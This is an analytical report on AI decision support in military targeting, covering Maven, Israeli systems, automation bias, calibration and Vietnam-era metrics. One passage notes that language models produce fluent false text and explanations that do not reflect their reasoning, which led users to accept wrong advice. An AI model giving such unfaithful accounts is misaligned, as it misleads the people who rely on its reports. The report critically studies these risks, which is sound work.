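# Algorithmic Confidence and Experienced Human Judgement in Military Strategy

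## What the choice is and who faces it

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. The software gives an officer or official an assessment or recommendation, often with a figure for how likely it is to be right, and that person decides what to do. The decision is easy when the software's output agrees with the judgement of someone with long experience, though it may still be wrong. This report examines the harder case, in which the two disagree.

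Suppose a screen in a headquarters shows a two-storey building, labels it an enemy command post with 90% confidence, and recommends a strike by an aircraft that can be overhead in twelve minutes. An intelligence officer who has followed that district for six years doubts the label. The vans outside and the men with radios fit a command post, but they also fit the relief agency that used to rent the ground floor, and she remembers that the agency came back every winter. She cannot prove in twelve minutes that the label is wrong. The commander can strike, wait or ask for another look. Waiting is also dangerous, because if the label is right, the people in that building are directing fire at his troops.

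### The terms

The software in this scene is a decision support system, which analyses information and offers a person an assessment or recommendation that the person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, as does a report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The definition excludes a gun that picks its own targets and fires, but it includes a map that helps a commander decide where to put the gun, as well as many tools unrelated to strikes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists proposed uses that range from resupply and mass-casualty care to forecasts of political instability.

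Experienced judgement means a decision based on long practice and knowledge of context, including knowledge that is in no database. The officer's memory of the relief agency is an example. Such judgement can fail when the memory is out of date, and the agency may have left for good last spring.

The 90% on the screen is a confidence figure, the probability or score that a system attaches to its own output. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a well-calibrated system labels a hundred buildings as command posts at 90% confidence, about ninety should be command posts. The base rate is the share of all candidates that belong to the class sought. If five of the district's thousand buildings house a command post, the base rate is 0.5%. The commander's screen shows only the confidence figure, but he also needs the system's calibration and the base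 rate to judge how much to trust it.

Two kinds of mistake are possible. A false positive is treating a civilian person or site as a military target, which in the scene means bombing the relief agency. A false negative is missing a real military target, which leaves the command post operating. Civilian harm mitigation means the staff and procedures that map civilian presence before strikes and investigate harm afterwards. In the scene, these staff should have mapped the relief agency.

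People can also trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following its advice more than its accuracy warrants, as the commander would if he struck because of the 90% and dismissed a sound objection. Kahn and colleagues distinguish acting on bad advice from failing to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Their example of aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The case reverses the usual picture of a cautious human restraining a machine that is too quick to recommend attack.

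### Tactical, operational, strategic

Military writers separate three levels of war. The tactical level covers a single engagement or strike, the operational level covers a campaign, and the strategic level covers the political aims that force is meant to serve. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, describes targeting as the link between them, with tactical actions serving operational objectives, which serve a strategic end state. In a strike on a suspected command post, the tactical question is whether the building is one. The operational question is whether the loss of command posts this week will slow the enemy's offensive, and the strategic question is whether the strike will bring a tolerable peace nearer.

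A strike that succeeds on one level can fail on another. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online strategy journal, describes such a case. Intelligence has found a senior enemy commander in a compound, and he is about to move. The identification is firm, and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But he is also in talks, through a channel that took months to build, with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. In British targeting doctrine, according to the essay, the legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers "should we?", a question that no fixed rule settles.

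The choice therefore falls to different people. An analyst decides whether to accept a label, and a targeting officer decides whether to propose the building as a target. Advisers assess the legal and policy questions, and the commander decides whether to strike. Some decisions go to higher authorities. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, commanders treat targets as "sensitive" when the likely physical and collateral effects exceed thresholds for notifying national authorities. The category can also include strikes with adverse political consequences. According to *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, interest in AI is especially strong in the middle of this range, at the operational level, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly.

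### From sensor to strike

Doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways, but eight steps cover it: gather, merge, nominate, rank, check, approve, strike, assess.

Militaries gather information from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports, then merge it on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how analysts used to move between disconnected systems and even printouts from terminals in different places. By 2024, the American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources through a single platform.

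To nominate something is to put it forward as a possible target. At this stage, a vision model scans the imagery and draws a yellow box around whatever it detects, and a person is supposed to confirm the label. NATO keeps a candidate target list for entities that nobody has yet validated, and under its doctrine, calling something a "target" does not mean that a force may lawfully attack it. Software then ranks the possible targets, proposes aircraft or weapons for each, and compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

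Staff check a proposed attack on both factual and legal grounds. They estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended casualties and destruction. They also assess whether the attack is militarily necessary, whether it distinguishes fighters from civilians, whether the expected harm is proportionate to the gain, and whether the force has taken proper precautions. Someone with the authority then approves the attack, the aircraft or battery strikes, and staff assess the result, often from the same video feeds. This assessment should cover more than physical damage. According to Air Force doctrine, targeting is "not mechanical", the same action does not always produce the same effect, and a target matters only so far as it enables enemy actions that the commander needs to affect.

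The Air Force uses deliberate targeting when there is time to write a target into a plan, and dynamic targeting when a target turns up too late for that. An officer with a doubt has days to resolve it in deliberate targeting, but perhaps only minutes in dynamic targeting.

Software is now used at nearly every step of targeting, and the human role can shrink to a single step. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of the platform built by Palantir, an American data company, can run automatically until a person is needed to approve a target. Once the target is approved, the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This is Palantir's account of what its product can do, and it does not show how often any force works this way.

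Before the commander in the example looks at his screen, other people have decided which sources feed the map, what score puts a building on the list, and how the ranking weighs speed against risk. He sees a box, a label, a number and some ranked options. He can reject the building, but he cannot easily choose one that scored 60% and never reached the list, or decide to call the relief agency, because neither option is on the screen. The War on the Rocks essay calls this the "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees.

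Software is only partly to blame, since staffs have always filtered what reaches a commander. CSIS recounts that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched because there were too few analysts. Software changes how far anyone can question the filtering. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Nobody can do this for a nomination that passed through a model without leaving a usable record.

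Regulation has been slow to address this. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support. They think this gap rests on a mistaken assumption that systems leave human judgement intact if they influence the use of force but do not carry it out.

### The systems in use

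The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military platform that merges intelligence feeds and helps staff find, rank and process targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. American forces have used it heavily in the Iran war of 2026, and in earlier exercises it let about twenty people do the work of a targeting cell that had once needed some two thousand. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every American combatant command already used it by March, when the Pentagon moved to give it permanent funding. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, including the reserves; some 5,500 Marines had used it in one month last summer. CSIS puts the total at roughly 80,000 users, a projection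 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but nobody has published a count.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender searches records to identify suspected combatants. Accounts conflict on how closely officers reviewed the results. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that oversight was extensive before October 2023 and became much looser afterward. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds per target was probably wrong, and point to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. In both accounts, people set the rules under which the software ran.

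Ukraine's Delta brings battlefield sensor data together, lets users query it, and offers recommendations drawn from it.

### Three kinds of model, three kinds of error

A platform such as Maven contains several kinds of model, and a sensible doubt about one may be beside the point for another.

An image classifier assigns a label and a score to something in a picture. The label can be wrong, and the risk grows when the scene differs from the classifier's training images. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston but would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An enemy may also try to deceive the classifier. These are at least errors of fact, which a second sensor or a person on the ground can sometimes correct.

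An optimiser searches for the best option under a stated goal and limits. Maven's optimiser, called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, matches weapons to targets. Its recommendation can be bad even when its arithmetic is perfect, because the target was misidentified or something important was missing from the inputs. For example, ceasefire talks don't affect the recommendation unless someone has entered them as a constraint.

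A language model generates text. In Maven, where Anthropic's Claude has filled this role, it can answer an analyst's questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. Such models generate fluent text that is false. They also generate explanations that don't reflect how they arrived at a recommendation, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

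The three are combined on a working screen. If a classifier mislabels the relief agency as a target, the optimiser assigns an aircraft to it and the language model writes a persuasive paragraph about why it matters. The 90% applies only to the label, but because it appears next to the recommendation, a tired reader may take it for the probability that the strike is wise.

### Informing and prevailing

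Debate about these systems often merges two questions: whether AI should inform a decision at all, and whether its output should prevail when it conflicts with human judgement. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. That answers the first question but not the second, which the commander faces when the officer who remembers the relief agency disagrees with the system.

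David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted in the same article, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. The distinction matters for law and command, but it does not settle whether the commander's judgement or the AI's output prevails. A commander who keeps the final approval but always follows the output has let it prevail while remaining formally in charge. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the related point that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. When there is no time to look into a doubt, people fall back on some default, and a headquarters does better to choose that default beforehand than to discover it during an attack.

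The right answer may also differ by level. Whether a launcher is in a given field is a present fact, so a force can check a classifier by comparing its past labels with what the force later found. A good record on that task is weak evidence that an algorithm can predict what an enemy government will do after a strike, because that has not happened yet, and Probasco and colleagues class such questions among those whose uncertainty no amount of data can remove.

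There are three main positions on these questions. Supporters of wide use hold that AI improves military decisions because it handles more information, faster, than any human staff. Critics hold that algorithm-led strategy invites tactical error and strategic failure. In such a strategy, machine outputs set the options, pace or priorities and people mainly approve them, as when a headquarters works down a ranked list each morning and measures the war by how much of the list it has cleared. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* makes part of the critics' argument, drawing on Clausewitz's account of friction in war and Robert McNamara's reliance on body counts in Vietnam, but it recommends AI as a tool to assist human decisions. Others would have machines analyse data in bulk and people judge context and purpose. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* argues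 for this kind of partnership at the strategic level, where it finds that Western forces still lack a sufficient concept for using AI.

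## The case that AI improves speed and information handling

Supporters of wide use of AI now run the US armed forces and have turned their view into orders. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, issued its current AI strategy on 9 January. In it Pete Hegseth, the secretary, directs every part of the department to join an "AI-first" fighting force. He starts seven lead projects, including one to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) for decision support, from campaign planning down to the strike. He argues that military AI will remain a race, so "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. In a bureaucracy the word usually means that the offices concerned agree. Among AI researchers it means that a system does what its makers intend,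 and on that reading the sentence is much more alarming, because it accepts a risk that military AI will not do what its makers intend.

Other officials talk the same way. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a statement published by ExecutiveGov. Hegseth told senators this spring that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles", among many other areas, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

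Commanders and developers put more emphasis than Hegseth on how AI helps people make decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the war against Iran, said in a March video that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (full remarks in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In written testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the Maven team put engineers next to operators to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Hegseth is mainly talking about how fast the department adopts software, and Cooper about how fast a headquarters decides with it, so an officer can agree with Cooper and still think that Hegseth is fielding models too soon.

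### More data than a staff can read

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% on analysis. If software halved the time spent assembling data, an analyst on a ten-hour shift would have more than five hours for analysis instead of eighteen minutes.

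Cukor's percentages are a founder's recollection rather than a measurement, but people who worry about military AI accept the general point. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting but acknowledges that AI handles information at speeds no human team can match. AI also helps with work other than targeting. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division, which must be able to deploy anywhere within 18 hours, has built its own tools inside Maven to combine personnel and equipment data. Its leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work. This use is the easiest part of the case to accept, because mistakes in an equipment list do less harm than mistakes in a target list.

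Someone has to check the targets the software picks out, but often nobody checks whether it missed any. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominate its training images.

Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* reports Central Command's answer, given to Bloomberg by its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. On that view, the 60% figure is less damning than it looks, because no analyst would otherwise see most of the images. This is a good reply for footage that would otherwise go unwatched, but a weaker one where software takes over images that analysts used to study. It also does not address launchers that the software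 misses, since no one has a reason to open those images.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Supporters' best-known figure, that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people did the work of more than 2,000, comes from Probasco's (2024) CSET case study, *Building the Tech Coalition*. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to Probasco, the corps used the system to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, reputedly the most efficient in US military history.

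Probasco compares two staff head counts and treats performance as equal. She gives no figure for the time from detection to strike, the number of targets per day or the share of targets that the cell identified correctly, and she doesn't say who judged the performance equal. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and observed one development exercise. She set out to study how the Army and its suppliers built the system, not to run a trial, and she says that its details and application were not her focus.

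The settings also differ. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live rounds against practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a war, against people who were trying to hide. Some of the reduction in staff may also come from two decades of improvements in networks and satellites. Probasco doesn't say whether the twenty people include the company engineers her team saw working beside the soldiers.

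Later writers have enlarged the claim. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that American units cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Her comparison didn't measure time or accuracy, and the factor appears to be the staffing ratio, 2,000 to 20, applied to time instead. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* turned another of her figures into a rate of 1,000 targets per hour. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of twenty would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Many dismissals take less than that, but a decision about a building like the one with the vans outside takes much longer.

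Even read strictly, the result is striking, because a staff one hundredth the size did work that its participants thought was equally good. Probasco also gives some evidence that users didn't trust the software blindly. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, and operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. They could do this partly because the developers were in the room and revised the software every 90 days. A headquarters that uses Maven to cut staff in wartime might have nobody free to notice such problems. CSET lists this among the organisational risks, warning against under-resourced decisions based on a false idea of what the software can do.

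### Deciding before the enemy adapts

A mobile missile launcher illustrates the argument from tempo. Suppose its crew drives out of a tunnel, fires and returns to cover in twenty minutes. A headquarters that needs fifteen minutes from detection to impact will hit the launcher, but one that needs forty will hit an empty field, however good its intelligence was. Over many such rounds, the slower side suffers more than the direct losses, because its crews must hide more and fire less, and its commanders issue orders for a situation that has already changed.

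This is what Cooper means by deciding faster than the enemy can react. By the second week of the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. The fall is consistent with Cooper's argument, although a bombing campaign of that size would have reduced attacks even with slower software.

Extra speed helps only when it gets a force past some threshold. If a launcher stays exposed for twenty minutes, cutting the targeting cycle from fifteen minutes to ten gains nothing, because both are fast enough to hit it. Neither cycle time helps a cabinet decide whether to widen a war.

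AI speeds up processing more than it speeds up the whole decision. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted by CSIS from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Suppose these gains multiply to fiftyfold, and that a strike used to need an hour of gathering and sorting and 20 minutes of human checks. The hour would shrink to just over a minute, but the total would fall only from 80 minutes to about 21, slightly less than a fourfold gain. Human checks would take up nearly all the remaining time, so any pressure to go faster would fall on the checkers. If the software also produced ten times as many candidate targets, the checkers would have to let a queue build up or spend less time on each target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster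 than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

Proponents argue that a force can use the saved time for checking. If a target will be gone in thirty minutes, cutting data gathering from twenty-five minutes to five gives staff twenty-five minutes for a second look instead of five. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour.

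AI's speed may help commanders, but that depends on how they use the time it saves, and the Pentagon's strategy rewards speed. Hegseth orders monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle time, along with metrics for usage and mission impact, but no count of wrong target nominations. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech on the strategy, which Air University published, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

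Officials' evidence from the war has the same bias towards output. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Stanley, in a sworn statement in June, credited Maven with helping US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours. That number would be the same whether every target was correct or one in ten was a mistake. The context also matters because Stanley was arguing, in a lawsuit over the turbines that power an xAI data centre, that the company's work is vital to national security, and he credited xAI's Grok model with the efficiency. In March, Manson's sources had called Anthropic's Claude central to the same campaign. Neither account includes data that would separate either model's contribution from that of Maven's older parts or of extra aircraft and crews.

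Some who welcome AI's speed do so with conditions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits AI with faster operations but says analysts must know when to question a recommendation. In Small Wars Journal (2026), the scholar Paul Lushenko calls tools like Maven strong assets for national defence and says it is imperative to have guidelines on their use and on who answers for misuse.

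It is hard to say where the argument from tempo should stop, because if the faster side wins, the person who approves each strike eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and he repeated at a Pentagon briefing in April that they are "always in the loop", as NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports. But the revised American targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg has seen, allows that the speed of future fighting and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, a passage that haqqin.az's *У Пентагона новая доктрина* ("The Pentagon Has a New Doctrine") relays in Russian. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its present AI does not select and engage targets by itself and that commanders control every decision. The two statements can both be true, since the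 doctrine concerns future fighting and the official was describing current systems.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a strike is not necessarily safer. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) names thirteen American service members who died in the Iran operation, and DefenseScoop reports that an Iranian drone attack in Kuwait caused some of the earliest deaths.

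Delaying a strike can also kill civilians. Iran aimed its drones and missiles at Israel and Arab states as well as at American forces. A launcher that survives because an analyst wanted another hour may fire on a city that evening. Cooper calls each of more than 7,500 interceptions "a life saved". This can't be literally true, because some of those weapons would have hit nothing, but the danger to civilians was real.

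A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two risks compare. Suppose an hour's checking would settle what the building on the commander's screen is. If it is a command post, the delay leads to two soldiers' deaths on average. If it is the relief agency, an immediate strike kills thirty people. When the command post label is 90% likely to be right, waiting leads to 1.8 expected deaths and striking at once leads to 3. At 95%, the figures are 1.9 and 1.5, so striking at once leads to fewer expected deaths. The two options are equal at just under 94%.

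The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, and it gives soldiers' and civilians' deaths equal weight. But supporters are right that waiting risks lives, and that a commander who ignores this is miscounting. The calculation also shows how much can depend on a few percentage points of probability that he reads off a screen. Faster information helps the cautious officer too. If she could settle the doubt in ten minutes, waiting would lead to 0.3 expected deaths at the 90% level, and there would be far less reason to strike first.

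Hegseth applies the same reasoning to the fielding of software. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, offered a supporting example in May when he said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran war. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports Conley's view that the service used the machine learning tools it had out of necessity. If he is right, the service would have lost aircraft by waiting longer for a better-tested tool. This is one general's estimate, and it doesn't fully apply to targeting, because a tool that proposes targets puts much of the risk on people outside the force, while a force that uses an immature tool to protect its own aircraft takes most of the risk itself.

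### One standard for every case

Two analysts can read the same image differently, and one analyst can read it differently at the end of a night shift. Fear makes this worse, as the crew of the Vincennes showed. An image classifier with fixed settings gives the same image the same score every time. Research comparing statistical rules with expert prediction gives some general support to the argument that this consistency is useful. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with room for error at each stage, from collecting data to granting permission. Software also lets a commander change the standard for the whole force at once, which he can't do with tired people. If he decides that 80% confidence is too low to nominate a target, he can raise the threshold to 95%.

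However, applying the same standard everywhere also repeats any error in it. A classifier that mistakes a certain rooftop dish for a military antenna will do so on every such roof in the country. Twenty analysts would probably disagree about some of those roofs, and their disagreement would signal a possible error. The argument from consistency also fits classifiers much better than language models, which can answer the same question differently when a user rewords it.

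Proponents reasonably answer that a repeated error is easier to find and fix than twenty people's scattered ones. The soldiers who traced poor results to the weather did that. This approach works only if someone compares the labels with what was there, and if the model stays in place long enough for people to learn its faults. Hegseth wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Each replacement may remove old errors and introduce new ones, so what an officer learned about where the last model failed may no longer apply.

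### Better information and civilian lives

The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that an unnamed defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The reasoning behind such a claim is plausible. Maven can put civilian populations on the same map as targets and friendly forces. A planner who sees a clinic beside an ammunition store can choose a smaller bomb, strike at night when the clinic is empty, or leave the store alone. Better tracking may let a crew hold fire until a vehicle has left a market.

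All of this requires somebody to have recorded the clinic. The New Republic's article is mainly about the Pentagon's deep cuts to its civilian harm mitigation staff, who do that kind of work. Official statements also tend to treat hitting the aim point and hitting the right target as the same kind of precision, but a weapon can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy the wrong building.

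The little evidence on the claim itself contradicts it. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied American strikes in Somalia when the military was first experimenting with AI. He found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), also reports no evidence that targeting became more accurate. The increase doesn't show that AI caused the harm, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed. Maven has also improved a great deal since then, according to CSIS. These points weaken the evidence against the claim but don't provide evidence for it.

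Even a gain in accuracy might not reduce the number of civilians who die. If a force used to make 100 strikes with 4% on the wrong target, and software lets it make 500 with 2% on the wrong target, the error rate halves but the number of wrong strikes rises from four to ten. Supporters could answer that a faster campaign ends sooner and so kills fewer people overall, which may be true of some wars. To test this, a military would have to publish its error rates with and without the software and show that the extra strikes shortened the war.

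## The case that algorithm-led strategy invites miscalculation and failure

Critics of algorithm-led strategy think an army can strike the right buildings, quickly and lawfully, and still lose the war, and that this becomes more likely when software sets the options and the pace. A lower error rate would therefore not satisfy them. They argue that opponents deceive and adapt, so data about their past behaviour mislead. They also argue that the aims of a war are disputed and change while it goes on, so nobody can give the software a fixed goal. Staffs then make decisions based on what they can count, and the army fails despite a run of local successes.

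Most of this argument is older than AI. Its theory comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, and its main historical evidence comes from the Vietnam War.

### An opponent who reacts

Clausewitz wrote that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at Aberdeen, builds on that line in an essay for CSIS. An enemy studies the force that is studying him, and tries to change the rules if he is losing under them. In 2009, for example, Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to tap the unsecured video feeds of American Predator drones.

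An enemy can make a classifier's confidence scores misleading by using decoys. Suppose a classifier flags a hundred missile launchers at 90% confidence, and ninety are real. The enemy notices which trucks get bombed and parks two hundred decoys that look the same from the air. The classifier now flags three hundred launchers, still at 90% confidence, but only ninety, or 30%, are real. Decoys fool people too, but an analyst may wonder how an enemy short of steel tripled its launchers in a week, whereas the classifier only compares each picture with patterns from its training images.

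Data about strategic questions are much scarcer than pictures of launchers. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so Johnson expects that any model of such a crisis would have to rely on simulations. The Italian officer Vincenzo Gallitelli, in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, adds Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022 as events that were hard to predict from past experience. But many experienced people also got Ukraine wrong, so these examples show that war is hard to predict, not that software predicts it worse than people do.

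Johnson admits that human decisions in war are far from perfect, but he thinks people have an advantage in new situations because they can guess at the best explanation for what they see, while an algorithm extends patterns from its training data. He is mostly describing systems trained on fixed datasets for narrow tasks. Language models now propose explanations for new events too, so his claim needs testing against them.

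### Aims that nobody can enter as data

Even perfect prediction would not settle some of Johnson's questions, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, when a state should seek peace instead of escalating, and what to do if its allies disagree. An optimiser has to be given the answers before it starts, and governments often don't have them. Suppose a cabinet goes to war to stop missile attacks, and a month later most ministers want a ceasefire that keeps a nervous ally's support. The software will go on ranking targets by their value to the campaign against the missiles until somebody changes the goal, and the staff who work through the ranking each morning may be the last to notice that the goal needs changing.

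Existing command doctrine offers little protection against this. It governs who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but it assumes that commanders can still see their options, as War on the Rocks points out in its account of the triage trap. If the software has filtered out the option of waiting for the talks, everyone can follow the rules on delegation and still miss that option.

Johnson argues in a journal article that limiting AI to tactical work and leaving strategy to people would do little to contain the technology's strategic effects, because tactical decisions have strategic consequences. An example would be the decision to strike an enemy commander whose talks might lead to a ceasefire.

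### What the Vietnam numbers measured

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company and brought its management methods with him. His Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System tied spending to strategic plans by arranging the defence budget around missions. Systems analysis then compared how well different programmes served similar goals. If two missiles could destroy the same airfield, an analyst could ask which did it for less money. This is a sensible way to buy missiles, because everyone agrees on the goal and the analyst can estimate the costs.

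The body count, the number of enemy dead, was a poor way to judge the war in Vietnam. Officials turned to it because territory and captured towns meant little there. At best, it measured how many enemy fighters American and allied units had killed. To treat a high count as progress, officials had to assume that the enemy would give up once its losses were high enough, but the count didn't show how many losses the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, would accept.

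The count was also inaccurate. Units exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please their superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. Some of that doubt may be hindsight, but the finding suggests that the people who supplied the counts had little faith in them.

The Hamlet Evaluation System was a more serious effort and more closely resembles a modern decision support system. It began in January 1967 at the defense secretary's request. Each month, the American adviser in every district graded each hamlet on military, political, economic and social criteria. The grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, down to E, with a separate VC category at the bottom. Province-level officials reviewed the reports, and staff in Saigon fed them into a computer to produce a national picture.

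The army soon paid for an outside check. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), research teams questioned advisers in forty districts from August 1967, while students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers used these interviews to grade the hamlets, then compared their grades with the advisers' grades. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

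| Compared with the advisers' grades | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | not measured | not measured |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' own grades | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

On security, the advisers agreed fairly well with the other sources. On development, which included clinics, schools and public works, agreement was poor, and the residents' accounts of their own hamlets had almost no relation to the overall grade. This last finding is tentative because interviewers usually saw only five to seven people per hamlet and could ask them about fewer than half the topics, so the residents' grades were rough as well.

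Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to district level. They found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades, and part of their evidence was that grades did not rise over an adviser's tour. But advisers were more optimistic overall than the other sources, especially about development. Both findings can be true, because an honest adviser who overrated a clinic consistently throughout his tour would show no rise in his grades.

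The study had two larger limits. It tested only whether observers agreed with one another, because nobody had an independent measure of pacification, and observers who agree can all be wrong. The interviewers also couldn't enter hamlets in the two lowest categories because it was too dangerous, so the study left out the places where the war was going worst. In January 1968, after the fieldwork had begun but before the report came out, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. Even accurate hamlet grades would have described conditions in the countryside and given little warning of the attacks.

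Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable overall grades, as did advisers in districts that also had a civilian adviser. This helps the critics' case because the grades were better where the people giving them understood more of what they were assessing.

Vietnam also shows how local success can add up to failure. One report might accurately record that a unit won its firefight, and another that a hamlet's rating rose from C to B, but no report covered whether the operations together were producing a government that people would defend. Gallitelli cites Jon Krakauer's account of the same habit in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Pentagon tracked insurgents killed, operations completed and objectives secured. He argues that such measures often accompany overwhelming tactical victories that fail to achieve the desired end state. The 2,000 targets in 96 hours that the Pentagon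 credits to Maven are a count of this kind, and software makes such counts much easier to produce.

### The commander's eye

Someone has to supply what the numbers leave out. Clausewitz called the ability to do so *coup d'œil*, French for a glance, and defined it as the "rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long reflection. A commander who has it can take in a confused situation as a whole and recognise the decisive point while the reports still conflict. The officer who sees vans and radios and thinks they may belong to a relief agency has a similar ability, limited to one district.

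Clausewitz thought this ability was partly talent and partly developed through education, experience and repeated decisions under uncertainty. An officer corps can therefore lose it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI is eroding it. They attribute part of the damage to deference, because a commander who accepts recommendations day after day gets used to complying and stops forming his own view. Experiments are needed to establish how often people actually defer. They also warn of "delegated infopolitik", in which designers build political choices into a system where the commander can't see them. An example would be a default limit on civilian deaths for each class of target.

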